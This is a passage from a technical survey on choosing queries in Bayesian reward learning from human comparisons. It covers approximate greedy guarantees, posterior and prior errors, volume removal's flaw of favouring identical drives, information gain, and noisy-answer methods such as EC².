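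The ALuMA learner estimates each volume to within a third of its true value. In the worst case, its estimates are 4/3 of the true volumes for both parts of the query it picks, and 2/3 of the true volumes for both parts of the best query. The score is the product of the two parts, so the ratio of errors is (16/9)/(4/9) = 4, and ALuMA is 4-approximately greedy with high probability. The fixed-budget theorem then guarantees 22%. ALuMA has to estimate a volume for each side of each candidate in each round, and the computation grows with the fifth power of the number of weights.

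Gonen and colleagues also analyse the faster method of counting hit-and-run samples on each side. It is 2-approximately greedy if the best query leaves at least 4√λ of the volume on both sides. The learner can test for this while running and fall back on volume estimates when the test fails. The theorem requires far more samples than most systems draw. At λ = 0.01, with 500,000 candidates and a 1% chance of failure, it requires about 92,000 samples and a split at least as even as 40–60. These constants are loose, however. Suppose that 1,000 independent runs of the chain each stop within λ = 0.05 of the right distribution. Every estimated share is then off by at most 0.146, and if an even split exists, α is about 1.5. Gonen and colleagues report that in their experiments the best query usually split the region fairly evenly, and hit-and-run mixed much faster than the theory guarantees.

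One of their results shows that a small relative error can greatly increase the number of queries needed for a particular person, a problem that exact greedy selection does not have. They place m queries along a line and choose a target that has half of the prior probability. The query at the midpoint would rule out the other half, but an α-approximate learner may choose one that removes only a slice of it. As that half shrinks, so does the amount any query can be expected to remove. Thinner slices therefore stay within the allowed error, and the learner can move towards the midpoint through almost the whole pool. For any α above 1, there is a pool of this kind on which it needs m/⌈log₂ m⌉ times as many queries as the best policy does in its worst case. With 1,000 queries, that is 100 times as many.

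This does not contradict the general bounds on the number of queries, because the thin slices have very low probability and those bounds grow with the logarithm of 1/p_min. The remedy is to stop early and predict with a majority vote of the surviving hypotheses. Gonen and colleagues prove that if the target has prior probability P, then after α(2 ln(1/P) + ln(β/(1 − β))) times as many queries as the best policy needs in the worst case, hypotheses holding at least a share β of the surviving probability predict every answer in the pool correctly. For P = 1/2 and β = 2/3, the multiplier is 2.1α. An approximate learner that continues until it is certain can therefore need a hundred times as many queries as one that stops at a strong majority.

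### When live hypotheses drop out of the posterior

Golovin and Krause also translate an error in the probabilities into a value of α. Let p be the true prior and p′ the one that the learner uses. If there are constants c ≤ 1 and d ≥ 1 such that

c·p(h) ≤ p′(h) ≤ d·p(h) for every hypothesis h,

then greedy selection with p′ is α-approximate greedy selection with α = d/c. A query's expected gain is a sum over hypotheses, so using p′ changes it by a factor between c and d. Rescaling the posterior to add up to one changes every query's score by the same factor, which can't affect the ranking.

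If every probability is right to within 20%, then c = 0.8, d = 1.2 and α = 1.5, which guarantees 49% for an objective whose values do not depend on the prior. Removed probability uses the prior twice, to calculate both how likely each answer is and how much probability it removes. For that objective, α becomes (d/c)² = 2.25 and the guarantee is 36%.

The condition fails if p′ assigns zero probability to any hypothesis that is still possible, because c must then be zero and α has no upper limit. Every finite set of samples does this. On the grid of 100 million settings for the lunar lander's four weights, 1,000 samples miss at least 99.999% of the settings. The Hoeffding calculation shows that such a set can still score queries reasonably well, because scoring a query requires only the share of the posterior on each side, not the probability of each hypothesis. So zeros are not always harmful,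 but relying on the scores then requires some other justification.

That reason no longer holds if the learner keeps the same samples throughout. Some systems use a particle set, a list of hypotheses drawn once and then reweighted after each answer. With noise-free answers and even splits, each answer eliminates half of the particles. Of 1,000 particles, about 31 remain after five answers and one after ten. Every further query then has an estimated gain of zero, though a problem with a million hypotheses would need about ten more answers. Practical particle methods therefore copy the remaining particles and move the copies, for instance with Metropolis steps. Without these moves, the learner can never recover a region where it has no particles left.

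Variational inference, which replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simple family such as the bell curves, fails in a different way. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) point out in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* that the usual measure of closeness makes the approximation fit the posterior's main peak and neglect the others. Suppose eight careful weightings have a probability of 7.5% each, a hurried one has 40%, and the fit covers only the careful group. Three questions that each split this group evenly leave one careful weighting. If the hurried weighting would have produced the same three answers, its true posterior probability is now 0.4/0.475, or 84%, but a learner that carried its first fit forward is certain of the careful weighting. It therefore scores every query at zero, including one that would separate the two weightings and remove 0.13 of the prior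 mass on average.

Refitting the approximation to all the answers might correct this learner's error, because the hurried weighting would become the main peak after the first answer. The linear model with a log-concave posterior has no second peak to miss. The danger is greater for reward models whose posteriors have several peaks.

### Starting from the wrong prior

Cuong, Ye and Lee (2016), in *Robustness of Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning Against Prior Misspecification*, use a more forgiving measure of error. They add up the absolute differences between the two priors, a total that runs from 0 for identical priors to 2 for priors with nothing in common. For noise-free answers and removed probability, a greedy learner that uses p′ when the truth is p achieves at least

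(1 − 1/e) × the best policy's value − (4 − 2/e) × ‖p′ − p‖.

The proof uses the fact that switching priors changes any policy's expected value by at most twice the distance between them. The factor of two arises because the prior is used both to compute the average and to measure how much each answer removes. The total error bound includes this amount in full for the learner's policy, plus 63% of it for the benchmark.

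The constant 4 − 2/e is large, about 3.26. Moving 5% of the probability from some hypotheses to others gives a distance of 0.1 and reduces the guarantee by 0.33, about half its value, and moving 10% eliminates it. But omitting some hypotheses from the prior no longer voids the guarantee by itself. If the omitted hypotheses have a total probability of 1%, the distance is 0.02 and the guarantee falls by about 0.07. The guarantee is still an average over people, so it does not protect someone whose weighting is among those omitted. It also does not cover replacing a continuous prior with posterior samples, because the distance between a finite list of points and a continuous density is always 2.

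Cuong and colleagues prove a similar bound for the number of queries, but it is very loose. With eight hypotheses, a uniform working prior at a distance of 0.1 from the truth, and Cui and Nagarajan's factor, the extra term is about nine queries, even though asking about all seven cuts would always identify the true hypothesis. Golovin and Krause bound the worst-case number of queries without requiring a correct prior. They use the prior only to choose queries, and recommend making it as uniform as possible because the bound grows with the logarithm of 1/p_min.

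An objective is less robust if it counts every hypothesis ruled out equally, as long as its probability isn't zero. Cuong and colleagues give an example with four hypotheses, where the true prior gives the first two a probability of one half each. One query separates those two, and another separates them from the two impossible ones. If the working prior gives the impossible hypotheses even a tiny probability, both queries rule out two hypotheses and look equally good. The learner may then pick the second, which provides no information. Weighting hypotheses by probability avoids this.

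In their experiments, the prior mattered about as much as the choice between active and random learning. They trained logistic regression classifiers on seven pairs of newsgroups, with priors of different widths, and averaged accuracy over the first 150 examples. Active learning scored 83.4 with the widest prior and 73.5 with the narrowest. An equal mixture of four priors scored 82.7 with active learning and 78.9 with random examples, so random selection with the mixture did better than active learning with the narrowest prior. The same was true of the average scores on seven other data sets, 74.1 against 72.7. However, these learners approximated each posterior by its single most probable hypothesis instead of averaging over it.

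### Errors that do not average out

The results so far bound the error in a query's marginal gain. Guarantees are much weaker when the error is in the total value of a set of queries. In *Submodular Optimization under Noise*, Hassidim and Singer (2016) study a learner that picks k items from n using set values that may be wrong by a factor of up to 1 ± ε. An adversary chooses the errors, and looking up the same set twice gives the same wrong value. They prove that for any fixed ε below one half, no algorithm with a feasible number of lookups can guarantee much more than 1/√n of the optimum. Greedy selection can achieve as little as order 1/k of the optimum.

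Horel and Singer (2016), in *Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions*, show that errors can break the approximation guarantee even if they shrink as the problem grows, as long as they stay slightly above 1/√n. In their construction, some items are valuable, but the learner doesn't know which. A set's value is the number of valuable items it contains plus a limited credit for the rest. Almost any large set the learner tries contains valuable items in the usual proportion, so its size alone predicts its value to within a few per cent. If the lookup returns this prediction whenever it is accurate enough, the learner can't tell which items are valuable.

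This is compatible with the theorem for α-approximate greedy selection, because a small relative error in values can be a much larger relative error in gains. If a learner has achieved a value of 0.9 and the next query would add 0.01, a 2% error in the total is 0.018, which is larger than the gain.

For reward learning, the impossibility results are mostly a warning about method. Their proofs use budgets nearly as large as the pool, whereas a person may answer 20 questions from a pool of 500,000. Horel and Singer also prove that greedy selection keeps an approximation ratio of 1 − 1/e − O(δ) when the relative error in the values is ε = δ/k, where k is the number of queries. With 20 queries, greedy selection is therefore safe if the errors are well below 5%. Sampling errors also aren't adversarial, and they average out if the learner draws new samples for every estimate.

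A fixed particle set repeats its errors, but it also forms a prior over a short list of hypotheses. When answers are noise-free, the probability mass they eliminate is adaptive submodular under any prior, so greedy selection is near-optimal for the problem the particles define. Horel and Singer note that modest errors cause only modest losses when the approximate objective remains submodular. The particles' problem still differs from the real one, and the difference grows as answers eliminate particles.

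In *A Unified Approach to Submodular Maximization Under Noise*, Bhawalkar, Cai and colleagues (2025) identify a kind of persistent noise that an algorithm can overcome, in which the noisy values are correct on average and their errors are independent from one set to another. The algorithm averages the values of many related sets, which cancels most of the noise, and it loses only a vanishing fraction of the noise-free guarantee. Plain greedy selection still fails under this noise. Posterior samples do not meet the independence condition, because the same samples score every query and similar queries get similar errors. Reusing samples does have an advantage, since errors that two queries share don't affect which of them looks better. The method also needs a large budget. With 500,000 items and an error of 10% of the maximum value, the paper's formulas require at least 100 million lookups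 per value and a set of 841 chosen items to average over, which rules out a budget of 20.

*A Threshold Greedy Algorithm for Noisy Submodular Maximization* (Chen, Xing and Crawford, 2023) covers the favourable case, in which new samples are always available. Its algorithm compares each item's gain with a threshold and stops sampling once it is clear which is larger. It achieves at least a fraction of the optimal value, as close to 1 − 1/e as one likes, minus 2kε. If gains lie between 0 and 1, ε is 0.01 and each comparison may fail with probability 10⁻⁸, a gain 0.3 away from the threshold needs about 1,200 samples, whereas estimating every gain to full precision takes 99,000 samples each. However, the theorem applies to choosing a fixed set of items, not to choosing each query in response to earlier answers. A learner that uses one batch of posterior samples for all its queries would also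 save less, because most of its computation goes into drawing the batch.

### Beliefs that choose their own evidence

In active learning, the approximate posterior also determines which data the learner sees next. Phan and colleagues study this effect in Thompson sampling, a method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards. At each step, the learner draws one hypothesis from its posterior and takes the option that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Its regret is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best option. With exact inference and under standard conditions, regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step goes to zero.

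An arbitrarily small but constant inference error can provably make regret grow in proportion to the number of steps. An approximation that is too wide may keep choosing the worse of two options with some fixed probability. One that is too narrow may avoid the better option altogether, and if the worse option reveals nothing about how the two compare, the true posterior never changes enough to correct the mistake. In 1,000 simulations with two options and a misleading prior, the learner did worse than with exact inference when its beliefs were either 4.5 times or 0.3 times as wide as they should have been. The learner with narrow beliefs mostly stayed with the worse option.

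Bandit regret counts every inferior choice, while a reward learner is judged only on what it has learned by the end of a short series of questions, so linear regret doesn't imply that greedy query selection fails. But the narrow case has a close parallel in reward learning, where a learner that has dropped the hurried weighting never asks the question that would bring it back. Phan and colleagues show that occasional random choices restore sublinear regret for errors of this narrow kind, even large ones. The random choices can become rarer over time as long as they never effectively stop. Occasional random questions are a plausible precaution in reward learning too, though the theorem doesn't cover them, and they can help only if the learner can still raise the probability of a neglected hypothesis.

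Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, depends on which distribution comes first. *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (2022) shows that a Bayesian method that chooses options by their optimistic estimates has sublinear regret if the divergence between the approximate and true posteriors is bounded in both directions, but that keeping it small in one direction is not enough. Variational inference usually minimises only the direction that stays finite when the approximation leaves out hypotheses that are still possible. The divergence in the other direction then becomes infinite, just as α did when c was zero.

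### Checking a single run

The general guarantees depend on errors that a designer rarely knows, so a way to check how well a particular run has gone would be useful. Golovin and Krause's data-dependent bound seems to provide one. It adds up the k largest marginal gains currently available, and it holds however the learner chose its earlier queries.

But the learner has only estimates of these gains. With 1,000 samples, each estimate may be too low by 0.096 of the remaining mass, even if the amounts removed are exact. A safe bound for 20 further queries therefore has to add 1.9 times the remaining mass, which doesn't help because no policy can remove more than all of it. The bound works better for a single query. If the highest estimated gain is 0.45, the best query can't remove more than about 0.55, but no query can remove more than 0.5 anyway.

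To express the result in prior mass, the learner must also know how much prior mass remains. It can estimate this by multiplying the shares that survived each answer. For even splits, the worst-case margin of 0.096 allows an error of 19% per round, which over 20 rounds could make the estimate more than 30 times too high. Typical errors are far smaller. With 1,000 independent samples, the standard error of a share near one half is 0.016, and the product over 20 rounds would usually be off by about 14%.

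A fresh set of samples gives a better estimate of the chosen query's value. The highest of 500,000 estimates is likely to be too high because the learner selected it for being high. Scoring that query again with 1,000 new samples gives a margin of 0.05 at 99% confidence, half the original margin, because the margin has to hold for only one estimate instead of 500,000.

No such check can detect a hypothesis missing from both sets of samples. In the example with the hurried weighting, the learner's estimated gains were all zero, so its data-dependent bound would certify that no further question could help. Starting several Markov chains from widely separated weightings and comparing their estimates can expose this failure. Agreement among the chains is evidence, but not proof, that they have mixed, since all of them may have missed the same region.

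## Searching a continuous space for the best question

With a finite pool, a learner can score every query and ask the best one. But a car can steer and accelerate in infinitely many ways, so the learner can't list every pair of drives it could show a person. Sadigh and colleagues instead build each query by searching the space of possible trajectories, and they support the method with a bound from adaptive submodularity. The bound is correct, but the quantity it bounds can reach its maximum even when the learner finds out nothing about the person.

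### How the search builds a question

*Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) describes the procedure for a simulated road with two cars. The person compares two drives by the same car. Both drives use the same scenario (the starting positions and the other car's actions), so only the first car's steering and acceleration differ. The learner also chooses the scenario, so its questions can cover situations that are rare in recorded driving, such as a choice between two bad outcomes. The reward is linear in five features: closeness to the edge of the road, lane keeping, speed relative to the limit, heading, and closeness to the other car.

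Each round starts with posterior samples from an adaptive Metropolis sampler, which tunes its proposed steps to the positions it has already visited. Sadigh starts the sampler where the posterior density is highest. Finding that point takes a separate optimisation under the logistic likelihood, but under the simplified likelihood, min(1, exp(w·ψ)), the density is always highest when every weight is zero.

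The learner then looks for the pair of drives that achieves

max min{ E[1 − p(I | w)], E[1 − p(−I | w)] }.

I is +1 if the person picks drive A and −1 if they pick drive B, and E averages over the samples. Volume is the total of the posterior before rescaling, and each term is the share of the current volume that one answer would remove. The minimum is the share that the less helpful answer would remove. If p is the average predicted probability of "A", then "A" removes a share 1 − p and "B" removes p, so the score is min(p, 1 − p). Strictly, greedy selection should maximise the expected removal, 2p(1 − p). Both quantities are largest at p = 1/2 and fall steadily on either side, so they favour the same query.

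Once the samples are fixed, the learner can calculate how the score changes with each steering or acceleration command. A quasi-Newton method uses these slopes, and how they change between steps, to adjust all the commands together. It stops when no small adjustment raises the score. The person then answers the question, and the learner multiplies the posterior by the likelihood of that answer before starting the next round.

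### The bound and the first experiments

Sadigh proves that greedy volume removal, given ln(1/ε) times as many queries as the best adaptive strategy, removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume. This is Golovin and Krause's fixed-budget theorem, rearranged to give the number of queries.

The earlier proof that removed probability is adaptive submodular needed noise-free answers, but a similar argument works for volume. Let a be the volume that would remain after the answer "A" and b the volume that would remain after "B". Under the logistic model, a and b add up to the current volume, so the expected removal is again 2ab/(a+b). A noisy answer multiplies each hypothesis's mass by a number below one, without deleting any hypothesis. So a and b can only shrink as answers come in, and the expected removal shrinks with them.

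The theorem assumes much the same idealised conditions as Bıyık and Sadigh's. Sadigh acknowledges that strict claims about convergence generally can't be made without these conditions, and that even a perfect search could make little progress if no feasible pair of drives removes much volume.

The first experiments used a simulated user who knew the true weights. Sadigh measured success by alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the sampled weights and the true ones, which is 0 under the uniform prior and 1 when they point the same way. One baseline drew two hypotheses from the posterior in a random scenario and showed the best drive for each. This is a stronger baseline than random driving because both drives are sensible under some plausible reward. The other baseline scored a sampled set of queries and took the best. The continuous search learned significantly better than both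 (t = 122 and t = 35). These t values may be inflated, because the tests used 2,000 paired measurements, and those from successive queries in one run would not be independent.

In a further test, the algorithms chose feature differences directly, without having to find drives that produce them. Choosing actively still helped, but continuous search no longer beat searching a sampled set. Sadigh's explanation is that a sampled set covers the few feature dimensions well, and searching it can't get stuck at a local optimum. The advantage of continuous search therefore seems to depend on how hard it is to find real trajectories with useful feature differences.

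In the user study, participants answered ten queries each. They then rated drives optimised for the learned weights and for slightly and heavily altered versions of them, and preferred the drives from the learned weights. But the learner began from a reference distribution instead of the uniform prior, and most people ended up with very similar weights. Sadigh concludes that the study does not yet show that people can use the method to personalise a car, and attributes this to the features and the simulator. Nobody rated drives from the reference weights, so it is also hard to know how much the ten answers contributed.

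### Ten questions for the price of one search

In the five simulated tasks that Bıyık and Sadigh tested, running the sampler and the search for every query took 79 to 189 seconds. Choosing queries in batches of ten from a pool of random pairs avoids most of this wait. But high-scoring queries tend to resemble one another, and if a batch consists of ten near-copies, nine of the answers are wasted.

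They compare four ways to choose a batch. The simplest takes the ten queries with the highest scores. The other three start with the 200 highest-scoring queries and try to spread the choices out. Medoid selection groups the 200 into ten clusters by their feature differences and takes the most central query from each. Boundary medoid selection does the same using only the points on the outer surface of the set. Successive elimination finds the two most similar queries, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten are left.

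Theorem 3.1 in their paper covers simple top-ten selection and successive elimination. With batches of b queries, both methods remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy, but may need b ln(1/ε) times as many queries to do so. The proof relies on each batch containing the top-scoring query, which is the true greedy choice. Successive elimination always keeps this query because it drops a query only when a similar one scores higher. The factor b arises because the proof treats the other b − 1 queries as removing nothing. With batches of ten, guaranteeing 95% of what the best strategy removes in 20 queries takes about 600 queries, compared with 60 for a learner that updates after every answer.

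Even without the errors that the theorem sets aside, the bound wouldn't help a designer choose a method. It gives the same guarantee to top-ten selection, which performed worst of the four methods in a linear test system, and to successive elimination, which performed best. The two medoid methods have no guarantee because they can discard the top query, yet both did significantly better than top-ten selection. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019) addresses the same problem with random batches that favour variety, and also uses volume removal to score each query.

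The saving in time was large. The batch figures below are for successive elimination.

| Task | Seconds per query, one at a time | Seconds per query, batches of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79.2 | 5.5 |
| Lunar lander | 177.4 | 4.1 |
| Mountain car | 96.4 | 3.8 |
| Swimming robot | 188.9 | 4.1 |
| Ball tosser | 149.3 | 3.9 |

Part of this saving comes from the pool, since the one-at-a-time learner, unlike the batch learners, searched a continuous space. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge this bias but argue that sampling the posterior for every query would still be slow even with a pool.

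Batches should require more queries, because the learner chooses nine out of ten with out-of-date beliefs. They did in the linear test system, where the one-at-a-time learner got closest to the true weights for a given number of queries and the batch methods came between it and random selection. Search is easy in that system because the control inputs are the features. In the lunar lander and ball tosser tasks, the one-at-a-time learner did poorly, and Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that its search stopped at bad local optima. The quality of the search mattered more in those tasks than up-to-date beliefs.

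In a user study, ten people answered 150 queries chosen by successive elimination. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving, and 100 for reasonable ball tossing. The system also learned some unusual preferences, including one participant's preference for crashing over leaving the road. At the measured speeds, computing 150 driving queries takes about 14 minutes in batches and 3.3 hours one at a time. The study shows that people can use the system, but not that its queries were better than others, because it had no comparison method.

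### What a local optimum leaves unknown

The theorem for α-approximate greedy selection could accommodate an imperfect search if the learner knew how far each query fell short of the best, but finding a local optimum doesn't determine that gap. Suppose the other car is blocking the lane and the search starts with two drives that both pass it on the left. Small adjustments may lead to a pair that differs only in how much room each drive leaves. Comparing a pass on the left with one on the right might score much higher, but the search may have to go through low-scoring pairs to get there. The slopes are zero where the search stops, whether or not there is a higher peak elsewhere. Restarting from several places and keeping the best result makes finding a good query more likely, but doesn't give an α either.

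A finite pool removes this problem. The learner scores all 500,000 pairs, so apart from sampling error it finds the best one, and α is 1. But the guarantee is then relative to a weaker benchmark, the best policy that uses the same pool.

How much that matters depends on the task. With more than 99% probability, 500,000 random pairs include at least one from the top 1 in 100,000 of all pairs that the random procedure could generate, but a pair with that rank could still score much lower than the best one. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) uses a pool of the same size, and its driving task has ten control values per drive, or 20 per pair. Even if each value could only be high or low, there would be 1,048,576 combinations, about twice as many as the pool holds. The pool doesn't need to cover every combination, because the score depends only on the feature differences, but random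 controls may seldom produce the careful manoeuvres that would best separate two hypotheses.

### Two identical drives

Using a pool also doesn't fix a more basic problem with volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues prove that the objective reaches its maximum when the learner shows the same trajectory twice.

For two options the proof takes a few lines. The score is min(p, 1 − p), which can't exceed 1/2. If both drives are the same, ψ is zero, and the logistic formula gives 1/(1 + e⁰) = 1/2 whatever the weights are. So p is 1/2 and the score is as high as it can be. With K options, the expected removal is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers. K numbers that add up to one have squares that add up to at least 1/K, so no query can remove more than 1 − 1/K, and K identical options remove exactly that much. (The printed proof squares each hypothesis's prediction before averaging,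 whereas the objective averages first. The same inequality covers both cases.)

The person's answer to such a query is a coin toss. It halves the mass of every hypothesis, so half the volume disappears, but rescaling restores the learner's previous beliefs exactly. After ten identical pairs, each hypothesis has 1/1,024 of its original mass, so the learner has "removed" 99.9% of the volume, but its posterior still equals its prior.

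This also satisfies the guarantee. The volume left after a series of answers equals the probability the learner assigned to that series in advance. Ten two-way answers can come out in 1,024 ways, so by the same inequality no policy can leave less than 1/1,024 of the volume on average. A learner that shows the same drive twice in all ten questions leaves exactly that much. By this measure it matches the best adaptive strategy, although the theorem guarantees only 63% of that strategy's performance.

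Volume removal is a reasonable objective when answers are noise-free, because removing mass then means ruling out hypotheses. With noisy answers, it also counts mass that every hypothesis loses equally. For example, suppose the learner considers the hurried and the careful passenger from the first section equally likely. The passengers disagree about drives C and D, but both prefer A to B by the same margin.

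| Query | Hurried passenger picks the first | Careful passenger picks the first | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical drives | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0 bits |
| C or D | 0.73 | 0.27 | 50% | 0.16 bits |
| C or D, with the feature differences tripled | 0.95 | 0.05 | 50% | 0.72 bits |
| A or B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 39% | 0 bits |

Volume removal correctly ranks A against B last, but it can't separate the other three. Its score depends only on how unpredictable the answer is, whether because the learner doesn't know what the person wants or because the person has no reason to prefer either option.

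The same defect makes the first question arbitrary. The uniform prior gives the weights w and −w equal density, and their predicted probabilities for any answer add up to one. The average over the prior is therefore p = 1/2 for every pair of drives, and every pair gets the maximum score. Apart from small slopes caused by sampling error, the score is flat, so a local search stays where it started.

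Sampling can then bias the choice towards useless queries. An identical pair scores exactly 1/2 with any set of samples. A pair is very informative if half of the hypotheses are sure to pick A and the other half B, but with 1,000 independent samples its estimated p typically differs from 1/2 by about 0.016, so it scores slightly below the maximum. A random pool is unlikely to contain exact duplicates, but it can contain pairs with nearly identical features, which have the same advantage.

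Knowing the maximum also lets us calculate the missing α. An identical pair is always feasible, so the best gain is always half the current volume, and the slow progress that worried Sadigh can't occur under the logistic model. If a local search stops at a query with p = 0.4, its gain is 48% of the current volume and α is 0.50/0.48, or about 1.04. The learner can therefore certify that it is nearly greedy even though the search is non-convex. But the certificate is of little use, because a query with a gain closer to the maximum isn't necessarily more informative.

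### Why the method worked anyway

Volume removal had nevertheless produced good results. Bıyık reports that 15 people trained a Fetch robot, a mobile base with an arm, to reach for a goal without hitting an obstacle. With one system they gave a demonstration, then answered 15 comparisons chosen by volume removal. With the other they gave five demonstrations. They significantly preferred the robot trained with comparisons. Several complained that each query took about 45 seconds to appear, and one found it hard to tell what the comparisons were asking. The study shows that comparisons can be a good substitute for demonstrations, but other ways of choosing the comparisons might have done as well or better.

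Bıyık and colleagues conclude that volume removal succeeded because its search was imperfect. A perfect optimiser could ask someone to compare two identical drives, whereas a local search usually stops at two drives that differ, so the answer carries some information. In Bıyık's later wording, the method works "not despite the local optima, but thanks to them". The theorem assumes that search error can only weaken the result, but here removing the error could make the learner worse.

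This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not isolate it. The simplified likelihood may also have helped. Under min(1, exp(w·ψ)), two identical drives give both answers a likelihood of 1, so neither answer removes any volume. Pairs with larger differences remove more. Unlike the objective in the proof, this formula would lead a program to avoid identical drives even with a perfect search, if the program used it to score queries as well as for updates. The theorem would not cover such a program, because the likelihoods of the two answers don't add up to one.

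Another partial remedy is to let people answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues add this option to the choice model with a parameter, set to 1, for the smallest difference a person can perceive. Two identical drives then get "about equal" with probability 0.46 and each of the other answers with probability 0.27. They no longer attain the maximum, but they still remove 64% of the volume, and the upper limit for three answers is 67%. A learner could therefore come within 4% of the limit at every step while showing only identical drives.

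Volume removal remained in use after 2019. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes it as a state-of-the-art strategy while repeating the criticism. *APReL* (2021), a software library for learning rewards from comparisons, includes it among several objectives and warns that volume removal often presents very similar trajectories.

### Asking questions that people can answer

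Bıyık and colleagues propose information gain as a replacement. It can be written as

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)],

where H is entropy in bits. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the person's weights. Two identical drives have one bit of each, so their information gain is zero, the lowest possible value. The best query is one whose answer the learner can't predict but the person can give with confidence. Calculating the score takes about as much work as volume removal. (Whether information gain has a guarantee of its own is a question for the next section.)

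Suppose a robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and every speed up to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the one the person prefers. To cut the range in half, the robot could ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A perfectly consistent person would answer correctly and rule out half the range, but a real person would probably see no difference. Information gain accounts for this through the choice model, so a query about clearly different speeds scores higher.

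Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal by simulating 100 users with random weights in each of four environments: a linear system, a driving simulator, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a simulated Fetch arm. The users answered noisily according to the logistic model, and both learners chose from a pool of 500,000 queries. In all four environments, information gain needed fewer queries to align the estimated weights with the true ones. Adding the "about equal" answer improved volume removal, but it still performed worse than information gain.

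The simulated users also picked the option with the lower true reward less often with information gain than with volume removal, and the difference was greatest in the early queries. Random queries caused only slightly more of these mistakes than information gain, so much of the difference came from volume removal selecting unusually hard questions.

Bıyık and colleagues repeated the comparison with a continuous search instead of the pool, leaving out the Fetch arm because its many control inputs made the search too slow. Learning was still faster with information gain than with volume removal. Local optima may have helped volume removal, but not enough for it to match an objective that directly penalises uninformative questions.

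Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 in the tests with a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 queries in random order, 15 from each objective, without knowing which objective had produced each one. After each query, they rated how easy it was to choose and reported whether they could tell the two options apart. They found the information-gain queries significantly easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that people couldn't tell apart, significantly more than information gain did for driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005). Bıyık and colleagues report no significant difference for the Fetch robot.

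At the end of the driving and tossing tasks, participants compared two trajectories, one optimised for the reward learned with each objective. In both tasks, they significantly preferred the trajectory from information gain (p < 0.05). This is better evidence than alignment with simulated weights because it concerns the behaviour people get. But it covers only 15 people and two simulated tasks. The comparison left out the Fetch robot because optimising a trajectory for it took too much computation.

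## Noisy answers when the noise model is right

Information gain produced better questions than volume removal in those tests, but volume removal is the one supported by a theorem. The two objectives differ because of noise. Without it, they favour the same two-way queries, and the identification bounds cover both. Several researchers have looked for greedy methods that keep such a bound when people make mistakes. The results below all assume that the learner knows exactly how likely each mistake is.

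### Mistakes that average out and mistakes that repeat

Suppose a person answers wrongly 10% of the time, independently each time a question is repeated. The learner can then ask every question five times and take the majority answer, which is wrong less than 1% of the time. With eight hypotheses, it needs 15 answers instead of three and finds the true hypothesis about 97% of the time. The number of repetitions needed rises steeply with the noise. If the person picks the better option with probability 0.73, as the passengers did with drives A and B, the learner needs 23 repetitions for the majority to be right 99% of the time. Repetition still turns the noisy problem into a noise-free one, apart from a small chance of failure, so the earlier bounds carry over, multiplied by the number of repetitions.

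Repeating a query does not average out persistent noise, because a person who has misread one of the two drives may misread it again and give the same wrong answer every time. Only a different query can expose the mistake. A learner that treats repeated answers as independent can become badly overconfident. If the person picks drive C over drive D five times, Bayes' rule under the logistic model raises the probability that the passenger is hurried from 0.5 to 0.993. If the noise is persistent, the last four answers add no information and the probability should be 0.73.

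Persistent mistakes on different queries may be independent, or they may be correlated, as when someone misunderstands the instructions and gets a series of questions wrong.

### Binary search that looks for the mistake

*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) handles persistent noise by reducing it to the noise-free case. An answer pattern is the complete list of answers a person would give to every query in the pool, mistakes included. Because the noise is persistent, the pattern is fixed, and each query reveals one entry in it.

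Each hypothesis can produce several patterns of answers. In the simplest illustration, the person gets exactly one answer wrong, and each answer is equally likely to be the wrong one. With N queries, each hypothesis's probability is therefore split equally among N patterns. If every pair of hypotheses disagrees on at least three queries, no two hypotheses share a pattern, so the full pattern always identifies the hypothesis.

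Golovin and colleagues show that the natural next step, running generalised binary search on the patterns until all those that remain belong to one hypothesis, can perform very badly. For example, suppose there are 100 equally likely patterns and 100 queries. Under pattern 1 the person says yes only to query 1, under pattern 2 only to query 2, and so on. Patterns 1 to 99 all belong to one hypothesis and pattern 100 to another.

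Query 100 alone is enough to determine the conclusion. But every query separates one pattern from the rest, so binary search scores them all equally and may ask them in order. It then needs about 50 queries on average, or about n/2 for n patterns. Those queries identify the person's quirk, although 99 of the 100 quirks lead to the same conclusion. Breaking ties at random only reduces the average to about n/3. If pattern 100 is slightly less likely than the others, binary search always chooses the other queries first.

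The example is somewhat unfair, because the first hypothesis starts with a probability of 99%, so a learner that could accept a 1% risk of error wouldn't need to ask anything. But binary search can also waste queries when the hypotheses are almost equally likely. Suppose the pool has ten pairs of identical drives and one query that perfectly separates two hypotheses with prior probabilities of 49% and 51%. The answer to each identical pair is a coin toss, so it splits the patterns exactly in half. The decisive query splits them 49–51, so binary search asks about all ten identical pairs first.

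Volume removal has the same flaw because it is generalised binary search on answer patterns. The two are equivalent because the total probability of the patterns that fit the answers so far is the probability of those answers, which is also the volume that remains. The guarantee is sound, but it is for predicting every answer the person would give, including answers that reveal nothing about what they want.

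Golovin and colleagues also compared methods in simulation. The learner had to work out which of four economic theories described a simulated person choosing between lotteries, with logistic noise in the answers. Generalised binary search did significantly worse than picking queries at random, and so did uncertainty sampling, which asks the query whose answer is hardest to predict. With two possible answers, that query also removes the most volume. Information gain did significantly better than random.

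### Cutting edges between groups

Their own method, EC² (short for equivalence class edge cutting), ignores differences between patterns that lead to the same conclusion. It works as follows.

1. List every answer pattern with its probability, and group the patterns by the hypothesis that produces them.
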